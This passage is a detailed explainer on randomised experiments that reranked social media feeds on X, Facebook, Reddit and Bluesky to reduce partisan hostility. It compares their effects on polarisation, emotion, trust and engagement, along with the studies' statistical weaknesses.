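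In a later experiment, published in Nature in 2026, researchers randomly assigned active American users of X to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more active and took more conservative positions, for example on the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, perhaps because the algorithm had already led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in the chronological feed too. Neither switch significantly changed affective polarisation (how people feel about the other party).

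None of these experiments was designed to remove hostile posts. A chronological feed orders posts by time, regardless of their tone. Milli and colleagues found less anger in Twitter's chronological feed than in its engagement-based feed, but switching to time order also changes many other things.

Suppose an engagement-ranked feed has 20 political posts in every 100, eight of them hostile, while a chronological feed has 30, six of them hostile. Someone who reads 100 posts a day in the engagement feed but only 70 in the chronological one would see about four hostile posts instead of eight. They would also see slightly more politics, miss posts they might have enjoyed, and perhaps spend the time saved on another app. If their view of the other party stayed the same, the drop in hostile posts could still have had an effect that these other changes cancelled out. An experiment that moved only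 the hostile posts would better isolate their effect.

### A first test on a fixed feed

In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), Chenyan Jia and colleagues showed about 560 American partisans the same posts in different orders. One group saw the posts ranked by engagement. For the other two groups, the researchers moved down posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. They used human labels to identify these posts for one group and GPT-4's scores for the other.

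Afterwards, partisan animosity averaged 74.8 among people who had seen the engagement feed, 69.0 with the human labels and 69.3 with GPT-4's scores. Both reductions from the engagement feed are about a quarter of a standard deviation, so GPT-4's scores worked almost as well as the human labels. People in all three groups spent a little over five minutes on the feed, with no significant difference between groups.

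An effect measured right after five minutes of reading could soon fade. The posts also didn't come from the participants' own feeds, where people have chosen many of the accounts and have other things to read. Participants in a study may read to the end of a feed they would abandon at home, so the equal reading times are weak evidence that a real platform would lose no engagement.

### Raising and lowering hostile posts on X

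Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues tested the idea on people's own X feeds. Science published the final version of their paper, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, in November 2025. The 2024 version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, describes the method in detail.

The researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024, and 1,256 completed the study. A browser extension sent each person's "For You" feed to a language model, which picked out the political posts and checked them for eight things:

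- hostility to the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- a wish to keep a social distance from the other party
- biased judgement of politicised facts

A post counted as hostile only if it expressed at least four of these. The cheerful insult about sheep clapping for clowns expresses hostility and perhaps social distance, but probably not two more, so it would have kept its place in the feed. Even with this high threshold, about a third of the political posts in participants' ordinary feeds counted as hostile, and these made up 10.6% of all posts.

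The study had two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. The treatment groups saw an unaltered feed for three days, then an altered one for seven. In the lowering experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the raising experiment, with 529 people, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds that matched the participant's own politics.

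Jia told Northeastern University that the team avoided removing posts because doing so might raise concerns about censorship. Anyone who scrolled far enough could still find the lowered posts. Few people did, since exposure to hostile posts fell by 91% compared with the control group. In the experiment that raised hostile posts, exposure to them increased by 23%.

The researchers surveyed people before the study and the day after it ended. They also placed short surveys in the feed itself, at the same positions for the treatment and control groups. A control participant might see a hostile post followed by a question about their mood, while someone in the lowering group would see only the question. The table gives the difference from the control group. All scales run from 0 to 100.

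| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the study | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant, though the two for warmth after the study only narrowly so, with p-values of about 0.035. The 95% confidence interval for warmth in the lowering experiment runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. But the two experiments had different participants and separate control groups, so if hostile posts had no effect, the chance of both results moving this far in the predicted directions would be about one in 3,000.

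This thermometer measured only feelings towards the other party, so the change can't come from people cooling towards their own. The researchers detected no difference between Democrats and Republicans. Nearly three quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

### How much hostility it took

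Participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of which would ordinarily have been hostile. The experiment that reduced hostile posts therefore removed roughly 15 a day, and the one that increased them added about four. These figures are rough because a few heavy users pull up the averages.

Surprisingly, adding four posts had about as large an effect as lowering 15 in the feed. The added posts all came from the participant's own side, whereas the lowered ones could come from either, and people may take more notice of contempt for the other party when an ally expresses it. The confidence intervals are also wide enough that the two effects could differ considerably in size.

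In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that, of the eight attitudes, hostility to the other party, opposition to cooperation and biased judgement of facts were most clearly associated with colder feelings. A ranker that targeted only these three might achieve much of the effect while moving fewer posts, but this is a guess because the researchers didn't randomly vary the eight attitudes separately.

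### Anger while scrolling and attitudes afterwards

The effects on anger and sadness appeared only in the feed surveys. The day after the study, the researchers asked people how often they had felt various emotions while reading social media that week, and the groups did not differ significantly. Calm and excitement didn't change even in the feed surveys.

The anger people felt changed temporarily, while their attitude towards the other party still differed a day after the experiment. But the two measures aren't equally sensitive, because the later question about emotions had only five possible answers, from "never" to "all the time", and relied on people's memory of the past week. In the feed surveys, people were asked how angry they felt but not at whom, so the surveys measured anger rather than moral outrage.

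Jia told Scientific American, in *Algorithms really do create political polarization*, that the change in warmth was comparable to about three years of historical change in the United States. The historical change has lasted, but nobody knows whether this one did. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, a psychologist who was not involved, told the magazine that the effects might fade or build up over time. The six-month test of five rankers is better suited to answering that question.

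The timing may also matter, because during those weeks Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race and someone tried to assassinate Donald Trump. Hostile posts might have less influence in a less eventful summer.

An outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain saw the study by Piccardi's team as a direct challenge to the Meta experiment with chronological feeds. But the results are compatible if the effect depends on the number of hostile posts rather than on whether an algorithm chose them. Guess's team changed the whole feed and reduced uncivil language only as a side effect, while Piccardi's team removed most of the hostile posts from view and left the rest of the feed largely unchanged.

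### The effect on engagement

The 2024 version reports no significant effect on engagement. This table compares each treatment group with its control group.

| Measure | Fewer hostile posts: control | Treatment | More hostile posts: control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions per day | 1.53 | 1.49 | 1.65 | 1.53 |
| Share of posts liked | 4.96% | 4.15% | 4.48% | 5.46% |
| Share of posts reposted | 0.74% | 0.46% | 0.52% | 1.07% |

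Likes and reposts fell when people saw fewer hostile posts and rose when they saw more. The researchers concluded that any effect was probably small. But the repost rate roughly doubled in the experiment that increased hostile posts, and even that change wasn't statistically significant, so the study was too small to rule out differences that would matter to a platform. The final version in Science does report that people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on the feed and viewed fewer posts. This agrees with what Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found when they hid toxic posts.

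Hostile posts got no more engagement than moderate political posts, but political posts overall got more than non-political ones. A feed ranked by engagement could therefore show people more partisan hostility just by showing them more politics.

### A redesigned feed on Bluesky

William Brady, whose work on moral contagion linked moral-emotional words to sharing, led an experiment that compared three complete feeds. Nature published it in May 2026 as *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. Brady's reasoning, as he explained it to Kellogg Insight in *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*, was that algorithms learn what catches people's attention and amplify it, and that people who see the amplified content every day may come to think the world is angrier and more polarised than it is.

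According to Northwestern University's *Detox for social media*, researchers recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who already used Bluesky. For eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, each participant used one of three randomly assigned feeds. They had to log in twice a day, interact with posts at least three times a week and complete a weekly survey.

The engagement feed started from Bluesky's most popular posts and selected those most similar to what the user had liked. The chronological feed showed posts from across Bluesky, newest first. The third feed, called "diversified extremity", ranked posts by predicted engagement but adjusted the scores of political posts. It raised constructive posts and lowered toxic ones, as scored by the Perspective API. It also lowered posts by "superposters", people who had posted more than five times in 24 hours.

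This feed's formula used frequent posting as a stand-in for extreme views, because earlier research had found that the accounts that post most contribute a disproportionate share of toxic political content. It didn't measure how extreme anyone's views were, although news reports describe the feed as turning down extreme users. A moderate who posts ten times a day would lose rank, but an extremist who posts once would lose rank only if the post was toxic.

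The adjustment for tone was gentle, at least in the formula the researchers tried out before the experiment:

Score = ln(likes) × (0.965 × toxicity + 1.02 × constructiveness) / (toxicity + constructiveness)

The redesigned feed multiplies the logarithm of a post's likes by about 0.97 if the post scores 0.9 for toxicity and 0.1 for constructiveness, and by about 1.01 if the scores are reversed. A toxic post with about 1,370 likes would therefore tie with a constructive post that has 1,000. In this trial, about 11 of the top 250 posts in the engagement feed were toxic, compared with seven in the redesigned feed. A post that called evangelical Christians "absolutely terrifying" ranked near the top of both, because a post can condemn a group without using language that the classifier scores as toxic.

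### The outrage people saw

The share of posts expressing moral outrage was about 37% higher in the engagement feed than in the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% higher after it. If 10 of every 100 posts in the chronological feed expressed outrage, the engagement feed would have had about 14 before the election and 18 after it.

The chronological feed was closest to the overall mix of posts on Bluesky. The redesigned feed had a larger share of moral, emotional and group-related posts than the platform average, but a smaller share than the engagement feed. This makes sense because the redesigned and engagement feeds both started from popular posts, and the redesign only changed their order.

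Much of the toxicity came from accounts that users didn't follow. When toxicity peaked, 15.8% of the recommended posts from these accounts were toxic, compared with 10.0% of the posts from accounts that users did follow. A platform might therefore reduce toxicity without a classifier by recommending fewer popular posts from accounts that users don't follow.

Bluesky also grew during the experiment, with posts, likes and new follows increasing more than tenfold between August and December 2024. Brady and colleagues examined 2,862 accounts outside the study and found that those created after the start of September expressed somewhat more outrage than older ones, but no more toxicity. These newer accounts could partly explain why the gap between the feeds was wider after the election, since they gave the engagement formula more outrage to amplify.

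The redesigned feed showed slightly less constructive content than the engagement feed, even though its formula rewarded constructive posts. The researchers found two likely reasons. About 10% of constructive posts also counted as moral outrage, typically because they combined a reasoned argument with a sentence of condemnation, so the engagement feed, which amplified outrage, boosted them too. On average, superposters wrote more constructive posts than other people, as well as more toxic ones, so the penalty for frequent posting removed some of the best political commentary.

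### What people thought was normal

The weekly surveys measured perceived norms by asking people how common and how acceptable they thought certain posts were on Bluesky. This table shows how the engagement group's answers differed from the chronological group's. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Perception | Scale | Before the election | After the election |
|---|---|---|---|
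| Share of posts that are political | 0 to 100 | −3.22* | −0.98 |
| Share of posts that are toxic and political | 0 to 100 | −3.75* | −1.28 |
| Other people's acceptance of toxic political posts | −50 to 50 | −5.19* | −4.78* |
| Own acceptance of toxic political posts | −50 to 50 | −4.15* | −4.05* |

These results are the opposite of what Brady's reasoning would suggest. People with the engagement feed saw more political and toxic posts, yet before the election they thought such posts were less common. Throughout the study they found toxic posts less acceptable and thought others did too.

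The choice of posts may explain part of this. In political posts, the most common hashtags in the engagement and redesigned feeds came from Bluesky's communities of artists and book lovers, while those in the chronological feed were more about politics and the news. The chronological feed may therefore have made Bluesky look more political, even though classifiers found less political content in it. The finding on acceptability may arise because people who see more insults become more tired of them.

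Another difficulty is that the study's main analysis measured how accurate people's perceptions were, not how high they were. If someone believes that 30% of posts are toxic when the true figure is 3%, a feed that lowers their estimate to 26% has made them more accurate, whatever the feed itself contains. In Nature's peer-review file, one referee found this part of the paper confusing and asked the researchers to report perceptions and accuracy separately.

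### Attitudes, enjoyment and behaviour

The surveys had no question about how angry people felt, so the experiment can't show whether the feeds changed how outraged they felt. According to a referee's summary, people with the chronological feed showed less animosity towards the other party than people with the engagement feed, and perceived less dislike between the two parties.

The result for people's own animosity was only exploratory. The researchers had planned to make it a main outcome, but replaced it before the study because their sample was too small. A referee had pointed out that a study with 17,635 people found effects on affective polarisation of only 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations, but the planned experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.10 or larger. If the true effect is that small, a study of this size will usually miss it, and any statistically significant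 estimates will tend to be too large.

Both the engagement feed and the redesigned feed started from popular posts, so comparing them gives the best indication of whether people miss the hostility. Northwestern University's *Engagement-based algorithms amplify outrage and toxic political content* (2026) reports that the redesign didn't harm people's overall experience, and that they enjoyed it more after the election. But people can enjoy a feed more without using it more, and participants had to log in regularly whether they liked the feed or not. One referee asked for figures on time spent and posts viewed, which a company would want before copying the design.

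The feeds had no detectable effect on how people engaged with posts. If outrage spread from the feed to the reader, people who saw more of it should have liked, shared or written more outraged posts. They may have resisted its influence, or the experiment may have been too small to detect the effect. Another referee therefore asked the researchers to state how large an effect they could rule out.

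### Predictions that failed

The study is a registered report, which means that Nature reviewed and accepted the plan before the researchers ran the experiment. The journal publishes such studies whatever the results, so failed predictions are published too. The researchers planned to test whether engagement ranking amplifies hostile content, whether this distorts people's idea of what is normal, and whether it changes how they behave.

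The predictions about content mostly held, except for "intergroup" content, meaning posts about social groups. By the original measure, the redesigned feed showed more of it than the engagement feed before the election, and about as much afterwards. The researchers then compared their classifier with human judgements and found that it was right only 62% of the time. They replaced it with a prompted language model that was right 80% of the time, and the intergroup results were then consistent with the other content results. The change was reasonable, but they made it after the experiment. They also took the examples in the prompt from the same human-labelled posts they used to test the model, so the 80% may be too high.

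Support for the predictions about norms was mixed at best, and clearest for perceived hostility between the parties. The prediction that people would themselves engage with more hostile content failed.

The researchers also split the analysis into periods before and after the election, which they hadn't preregistered, and a referee asked why the election should affect the three groups differently. They didn't correct for the number of tests, arguing that they had predicted the direction of each effect. A referee questioned this, noting that they still treated effects in either direction as findings.

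The study also excluded people who missed too many surveys or used Bluesky too little. The referee did not think this exclusion was part of the plan. Of the 2,000 people who enrolled, 1,834 opened their assigned feed at least once and 1,475 met the survey and usage requirements. Among those who opened it, 21.8% of the chronological group dropped out, compared with 19.7% of the engagement group and 17.2% of the redesigned group. These differences weren't statistically significant. But if the chronological feed drove away the most irritable people, those who stayed would look less hostile even if the feed had changed nobody.

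The researchers filled in missing answers with the average for the person's group. This makes each group look more uniform without adding any information, so a difference between groups can seem more certain than it is. Analysing only the answers people gave would avoid this.

These weaknesses matter most for the finding that the chronological group had lower animosity, because much larger experiments on Facebook found no such effect. But Facebook's chronological feed shows posts from the friends, groups and pages a person is connected to, some of them angry partisans. The Bluesky version drew on the whole platform, so it may have shown participants a smaller share of posts from the partisan accounts they had chosen to follow.

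## The six-month test of five prosocial rankers

The Bluesky experiment was too small to detect a modest effect on affective polarisation. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, based at the University of California, Berkeley, had several times as many participants. Between September 2024 and February 2025, Stray and colleagues tested five rankers at the same time on Facebook, X and Reddit, with 9,386 American desktop users. They published the main results in March 2026.

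According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*, three of the rankers came from a contest with $60,000 in prizes. Entrants needed a plausible theory of how showing different posts could change people's attitudes, knowledge or wellbeing, and they had to avoid making the feed so unpleasant that people left. The organisers chose the other two rankers, both based on Jigsaw's work, themselves.

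### Recruitment and timing

More than a dozen market research firms sent a screening questionnaire to over 250,000 people. Participants had to use Chrome on a desktop or laptop computer and do at least 30% of their social media browsing there. About 17,000 installed the browser extension, and 9,386 completed the first survey and kept the extension for at least a week. Recruitment cost over $400,000, and the researchers say it took up nearly all the capacity of the American market research industry for a few weeks.

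Two sevenths of the participants were in the control group, and one seventh were in each of the other five groups. Everyone saw posts in the platforms' usual order for at least the first 14 days, so dislike of the prosocial rankers can't explain why so many people left in the first week.

The researchers surveyed people when they signed up, again in the week before the November election, and again shortly before the January inauguration. They compared how much each group had changed. For example, if the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties falls from 41 to 39 degrees with a new ranker, and from 40 to 39.5 in the control group, the estimated effect is −2 − (−0.5) = −1.5 degrees. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes lasting differences between the groups as well as anything that affects everybody, such as an election.

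The study lasted about six months, but by the last survey, in January, people had seen altered feeds for only about three or four months. The two Jigsaw-based rankers started on 6 September. The three contest winners started in early October on X and Reddit, and on 21 October on Facebook, only eight days before the pre-election survey opened. Each published estimate combines both follow-up surveys, so it averages over short and long exposure.

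### The five rankers

| Group | What happened to the feed | People |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Kept the platform's order | 2,729 |
| Uprank Bridging | Sorted posts and comments by constructive attributes | 1,312 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, but subtracted scores for toxicity, outrage and similar attributes | 1,400 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | 1,433 |
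| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defy expectations about each party | 1,391 |
| Add News | Added posts from reliable news outlets and removed nothing | 1,444 |

The group sizes add up to 9,709, apparently because they include some people who didn't complete the first survey. Google Jigsaw partly funded the two groups that used its classifiers, and its staff built those rankers.

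Challenging Stereotypes is based on research into what partisans get wrong about each other. People tend to think members of the other party hold more extreme and more uniform opinions than they do. They also expect opponents to see them as less human and less democratic than opponents actually do. And they believe their own side disapproves of engaging with opponents, although studies have found that doing so can improve a person's reputation. The designers hoped to correct these beliefs with posts in which a person or organisation takes an unexpected position, such as a prominent conservative praising a Democrat.

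To find posts that would surprise a given user, the ranker compared the user's survey answers with each post's position on nine subjects, including Donald Trump, immigration, abortion and climate change. GPT-4o estimated these positions. For example, someone who wants less immigration and usually agrees with Fox News might see a Fox News post in favour of more work visas.

The designers asked ChatGPT and Claude to suggest sources, then dropped those that rarely produced suitable posts. This left 139 Facebook pages and groups, 413 X accounts and 95 Reddit forums. On Facebook, The Hill, Fox News, The Daily Beast, The Daily Caller and Huffington Post Politics supplied the most high-scoring posts. Several of these outlets are openly partisan, which suits the method because a source can defy expectations only if readers know which side it is on.

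GPT-4o also scored each post from 0 to 1, and the ranker rejected any that scored 0.66 or more for provoking outrage or for pessimism, or 0.7 or more for conspiratorial content. It excluded posts with strongly partisan framing too. The replacements were therefore probably calmer as well as more surprising than the political posts they displaced, so the experiment can't separate the effects of calmness and surprise.

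Add News was designed to help people know more about public affairs, take more interest in politics and hold more accurate beliefs, while the other four rankers were designed to reduce polarisation. It took posts from the news outlets' own accounts on Facebook and X, and posts that linked to those outlets in news forums on Reddit. To avoid showing people stale news, it used only posts that were no more than 48 hours older than the newest one collected.

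Earlier research had found some evidence that such news could reduce hostility. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) asked people on Facebook to subscribe to news outlets that opposed their political views. Stray and colleagues report that polarisation fell by 0.03 standard deviations, or 0.96 degrees. Levy's participants subscribed to the outlets themselves, whereas Add News supplied a politically mixed selection without asking.

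Adding news also displaces other posts. At the 15% limit, someone who reads 100 posts a day sees 15 news items in place of 15 other posts. If some of the displaced posts were hostile, any benefit could come partly from their absence.

### The effect on polarisation

Averaged over all five rankers, the polarisation index fell by 0.027 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to −0.003.

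The average gap between people's feelings towards the two parties was about 40.4 degrees, and the rankers reduced it by 1.5 degrees, or just under 4%. On its own, this drop is significant at p < 0.1 but not at the usual 0.05, and the confidence interval runs from a fall of 3 degrees to a rise of about 0.1. The other part of the index, people's comfort with having friends from each party, also moved in the expected direction, by 0.065 points on a seven-point scale, but not significantly. The index gives a clearer result because errors in the separate questions partly cancel out.

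About half of the change came from people feeling less warm towards their own party. The combined measure of feelings towards the other party rose by 0.025 standard deviations, and the same measure for people's own party fell by 0.028. Neither change was significant by itself. If the thermometer gap changed in the same proportions, people became only about 0.7 degrees warmer towards the other party.

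Piccardi's experiment on X, whose result Stray and colleagues call similar to theirs, found a change of 2.1 degrees in warmth towards the other party alone. The comparable figure here would be about 0.7 degrees, a third as large. But Piccardi's team removed most of the hostile posts from people's view, which is a stronger intervention than most of these five.

The next table shows each ranker's results in standard deviations. Improvement means lower polarisation and higher scores for experience and trust. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

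| Ranker | Polarisation | Experience on the platforms | Trust in people generally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.068 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.097* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.041 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.025 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.078 |
| **All five** | **−0.027*** | **−0.038*** | **+0.062*** |

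The experiment wasn't precise enough to show that two of the rankers work and three don't. Prosocial Ranking Challenge was expected to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations in a single group. The actual estimates were about twice as precise as expected, but the effects were still too small to detect reliably. If all five rankers had a true effect of 0.03 standard deviations, each would have had roughly a 40% chance of a significant result, so about two of the five would have reached significance, as two did.

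The same caution applies to the two Jigsaw-based rankers. The one that also moved toxic posts down had the larger effect, but the difference was only 0.027, less than the margin of error of roughly ±0.04. Stray and colleagues say the two groups were not statistically distinguishable. Prosocial Design Network suggests that raising civil posts may not do enough unless hostile ones are moved down too. This is plausible and would agree with Piccardi's results, but the difference between these two rankers is weak evidence for it.

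*Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), the study's public registration, lists affective polarisation as one of several primary outcomes, along with mental health, political knowledge and support for partisan violence. A strict correction for testing ten outcomes would require p < 0.005. The overall result for polarisation (p ≈ 0.02) would fail, while the decline in people's experience on the platforms (p ≈ 0.002) would pass. The polarisation result is therefore fairly weak on its own, and the main reason to believe it is that it agrees with Levy's and Piccardi's experiments.

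### Worse experiences, more trust and little else

The researchers measured experience with four questions about each platform. People reported whether, in the past two weeks, they had felt a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful, come across something that affected them negatively, or seen content they thought was bad for the world. The four answers form one index, so a lower score can mean fewer good experiences, more bad ones, or both.

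Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of the decline in experience. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing, that people may dislike posts that contradict their beliefs, and that these rankers may have replaced posts people valued with posts from accounts they didn't follow. Replacement can't fully explain the pattern, because Add News removed nothing and Diverse Approval replaced people's political posts without a significant decline in experience.

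Some of the harm may be avoidable. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's own summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, says that the team had no real opportunity to test the rankers on users and improve them first. A company would normally do this before launching a new feed. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also shows that polarisation can fall without a clear decline in users' experience.

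General social trust rose by 0.062 standard deviations, or 1.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The question was whether most people can be trusted or "you can't be too careful", with no mention of politics. Trust was a secondary outcome, and the increase was only narrowly statistically significant.

The researchers detected no change in empathy for the other party, wellbeing, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, or knowledge of the news. The estimates for wellbeing and support for partisan violence are precise enough that changes of more than about 0.06 standard deviations are unlikely. The estimate for knowledge is less precise, with a margin of error of ±0.09.

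Add News didn't improve knowledge either, although that was its purpose. In each survey, people saw five political headlines and judged whether each was true. One real headline reported that Kamala Harris would appoint a Republican to her cabinet if elected, and an invented one reported that she had promised to ban fracking. The headlines were top stories from Google News or altered versions of them, so people in every group had probably heard about many of them elsewhere. Five questions may also be too few to detect a small gain. Nobody knows how Add News reduced polarisation, because the expected first step, better knowledge, didn't show up.

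The experiment also provides little evidence about outrage. Once a week the extension placed a question in the feed, and one of the questions was whether reading the platform that day had made the person feel "angry, sad, or disgusted". The rankers had no detectable effect on the answers, but there were only 2,297 of them, and the margin of error was more than half a point on a five-point scale. Piccardi's team had found that moving hostile posts lower in the feed reduced anger by about five points out of 100, equivalent to about 0.2 on this scale. An effect of that size would probably have gone undetected. The question also combined three emotions and didn't cover whom people were angry with.

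### Time on each platform

The extension checked every minute whether one of the three sites was the active page. The table gives each ranker's change in minutes per day. The last two rows are the paper's published estimates, and the row above them is the simple average of the five rankers. An asterisk again marks p < 0.05.

| Ranker | Facebook | X | Reddit | All three sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
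| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* | −0.06 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.26 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 | +0.06 |
| Add News | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Diverse Approval | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 | −0.30* |
| Simple average of the five | −0.29 | +0.13 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Published result for all five | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* | −0.19 |
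| Published result for the two Jigsaw-based rankers | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* | −0.19 |

The last two rows are the same to two decimal places, although one is supposed to describe five rankers and the other only two. The published figures for likes, shares and other actions also match. This would be an odd coincidence, especially since Diverse Approval had the opposite effect to the others on both Facebook and X.

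The statistical model probably explains the match. For the pooled estimate, it compares people who enrolled on the same day, using data from the same calendar date and the same number of days after their start dates. People in the control group had no real start date, so the researchers gave them a nominal one of 6 September, or 14 days after enrolment if that was later. For example, among people who enrolled in mid-August, those with Add News were on day 27 on 1 November, while those in the control group were on day 56, so the model would not compare them. Few people with the three contest rankers had anyone comparable in the control group, so these rankers would have had almost no influence on the pooled estimate.

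The estimates for single rankers don't have this problem, because the control group was given the same start date as the ranker. The survey results use a simpler model, and their pooled figures are close to the simple averages. For polarisation, the pooled figure is −0.027 and the simple average is −0.026.

The published gain of 0.32 minutes a day on X therefore seems to apply to the two Jigsaw-based rankers, not to prosocial ranking in general. The average over all five is less than half as large. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute a day, about a sixth of the average time people spent there, without significantly reducing polarisation. A company that chose a prosocial ranker based on the pooled figure could see time on its platform fall instead of rise.

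The results support a weaker version of the engagement claim. For the two rankers that significantly reduced polarisation, total time on the three sites hardly changed. The differences were −0.06 and −0.03 minutes a day, out of about 8.5. The margins of error are around 0.3 minutes, so a loss of up to about 4% is possible, which would matter to a company. The simple average for all five rankers is a loss of about seven seconds a day, or 1.4%. These totals are only approximate because they do not equal the sums of the figures for the separate sites, a mismatch that is clearest for Challenging Stereotypes.

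People who spend more time on a site may be scrolling further to find what they want. This probably isn't the main reason time on X rose with Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, because likes, shares and other actions rose there too, by 0.48 a day from an average of about 2. Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms could become better for society without losing business. This ranker's result supports that conclusion, at least for desktop use of X. But Prosocial Ranking Challenge says the team doesn't know why time fell on Facebook and Reddit and rose on X.

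The averages may also hide differences between groups of users. In the pooled estimates, people who weren't Democrats spent 0.69 minutes a day less on the three sites, while Democrats' time barely changed. The difference was significant only at p < 0.1, and these estimates probably also describe mainly the Jigsaw-based rankers. But Democrats reported worse experiences, by 0.050 standard deviations compared with 0.015 for everyone else. A platform could therefore reach different conclusions about which users a new feed drives away, depending on whether it surveys their satisfaction or measures their time on the site.

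### How much of people's social media use changed

The extension couldn't alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their social media browsing. About half the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, but the extension recorded an average of about 8.5 minutes on the three sites. Before the rankers started, median use was 2.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 0.8 on Reddit and 0.2 on X.

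Stray and colleagues argue that the effect would be larger if a platform changed its feeds on every device. Most participants saw only a few altered posts a day, which supports that argument, but how much larger the effect would be is unknown. Ten times as many constructive posts wouldn't necessarily have ten times the effect, and people may tire of a ranker if they see its changes all day. The drop in reported experience could also grow.

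The extension's lack of phone coverage also weakens the results on engagement. Someone who found the altered Facebook feed dull could have switched to the ordinary one on a phone, and the extension would have recorded a drop in time spent even though the person was still using Facebook. Someone whose feed improved on the computer may also have spent less time on Facebook on their phone, which the extension would have missed.

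Many people dropped out of the surveys. The researchers had hoped for as many as 12,000 responses to the last survey and got 3,739. They think confusion about payment was partly to blame, since participants received $5 for each of two surveys that arrived months later. Only 53% of the main sample answered at least one follow-up survey. The polarisation result depends on these people, because the model can measure a change only in people who answered at least twice.

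Dropout was similar across the groups. The response rate was 53.4% in the control group and between 1.6 points lower and 2.2 points higher with the five rankers. But people who stay in a study for months may respond to a new feed differently from people who leave after two weeks, so the result may not apply to everyone who installed the extension.

The sample was 62% Democratic, including people who lean towards the party. This imbalance doesn't seem to have produced the main result, because polarisation fell by about the same amount among Democrats (0.026 standard deviations) as among others (0.032). It is a bigger problem for judging how Republicans feel about such feeds, because the published breakdown groups them with everyone else who isn't a Democrat.

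Among participants who hadn't used X before the rankers started, polarisation fell by only 0.015 standard deviations, which was not significant. Chance is a more likely explanation for this small effect than the rankers working mainly through X. When the researchers added people who had used X for up to five minutes a week, the estimated fall was 0.027, the same as in the full sample. A rough calculation from these figures implies an effect of about 0.05 among the people they added and about 0.03 among those who used X more. If the rankers worked mainly through X, its heavier users should have changed the most. However, the experiment hasn't shown that the rankers work for people who use only Facebook and Reddit.

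### Comparison with one-off interventions

*Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025), by Derek Holliday, Yphtach Lelkes and Sean Westwood, combined results for 77 other treatments from 25 studies, all meant to reduce hostility between the parties. (Lelkes was also a judge in the ranking contest and helped write up its results.) The treatments included correcting people's false beliefs about the other party, arranging conversations with opponents and showing party leaders calling for civility. On average, they improved feelings towards the other party by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale.

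That is far more than any of the feed experiments achieved. Comparing it with the 1.5 degrees in Stray and colleagues understates the difference, because 1.5 is the change in the gap between the parties. The 0.7-degree estimate for warmth towards the other party is the closer equivalent.

But the larger effects fade quickly. According to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025), three quarters of the improvement disappeared within a week and almost all of it within two. In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, people from opposing parties talked to each other about their idea of a perfect day. Their warmth towards the other party's voters rose by 9 degrees, but three months later the researchers found no trace of the gain.

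A ranker can keep running, so its small effect may add up to more than a larger effect that fades. Suppose a conversation between two people improves feelings by 5.4 degrees, and the gain falls in a straight line to 1.35 degrees after a week, then to zero after two. This adds up to about 28 degree-days (degrees multiplied by the number of days they last). A feed that keeps people 0.7 degrees warmer reaches the same total in about 40 days and continues to add to it. The feed also needs no effort from the user, whereas someone has to arrange each conversation and persuade both people to come.

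This calculation assumes that the feed's effect stays constant. Prosocial Ranking Challenge goes further and calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding". The experiment doesn't show that the effects are permanent or that they compound. It has no separate estimates for the two follow-up surveys, so we can't tell whether the effect grew or shrank between them, and the researchers didn't survey people after removing the extension.

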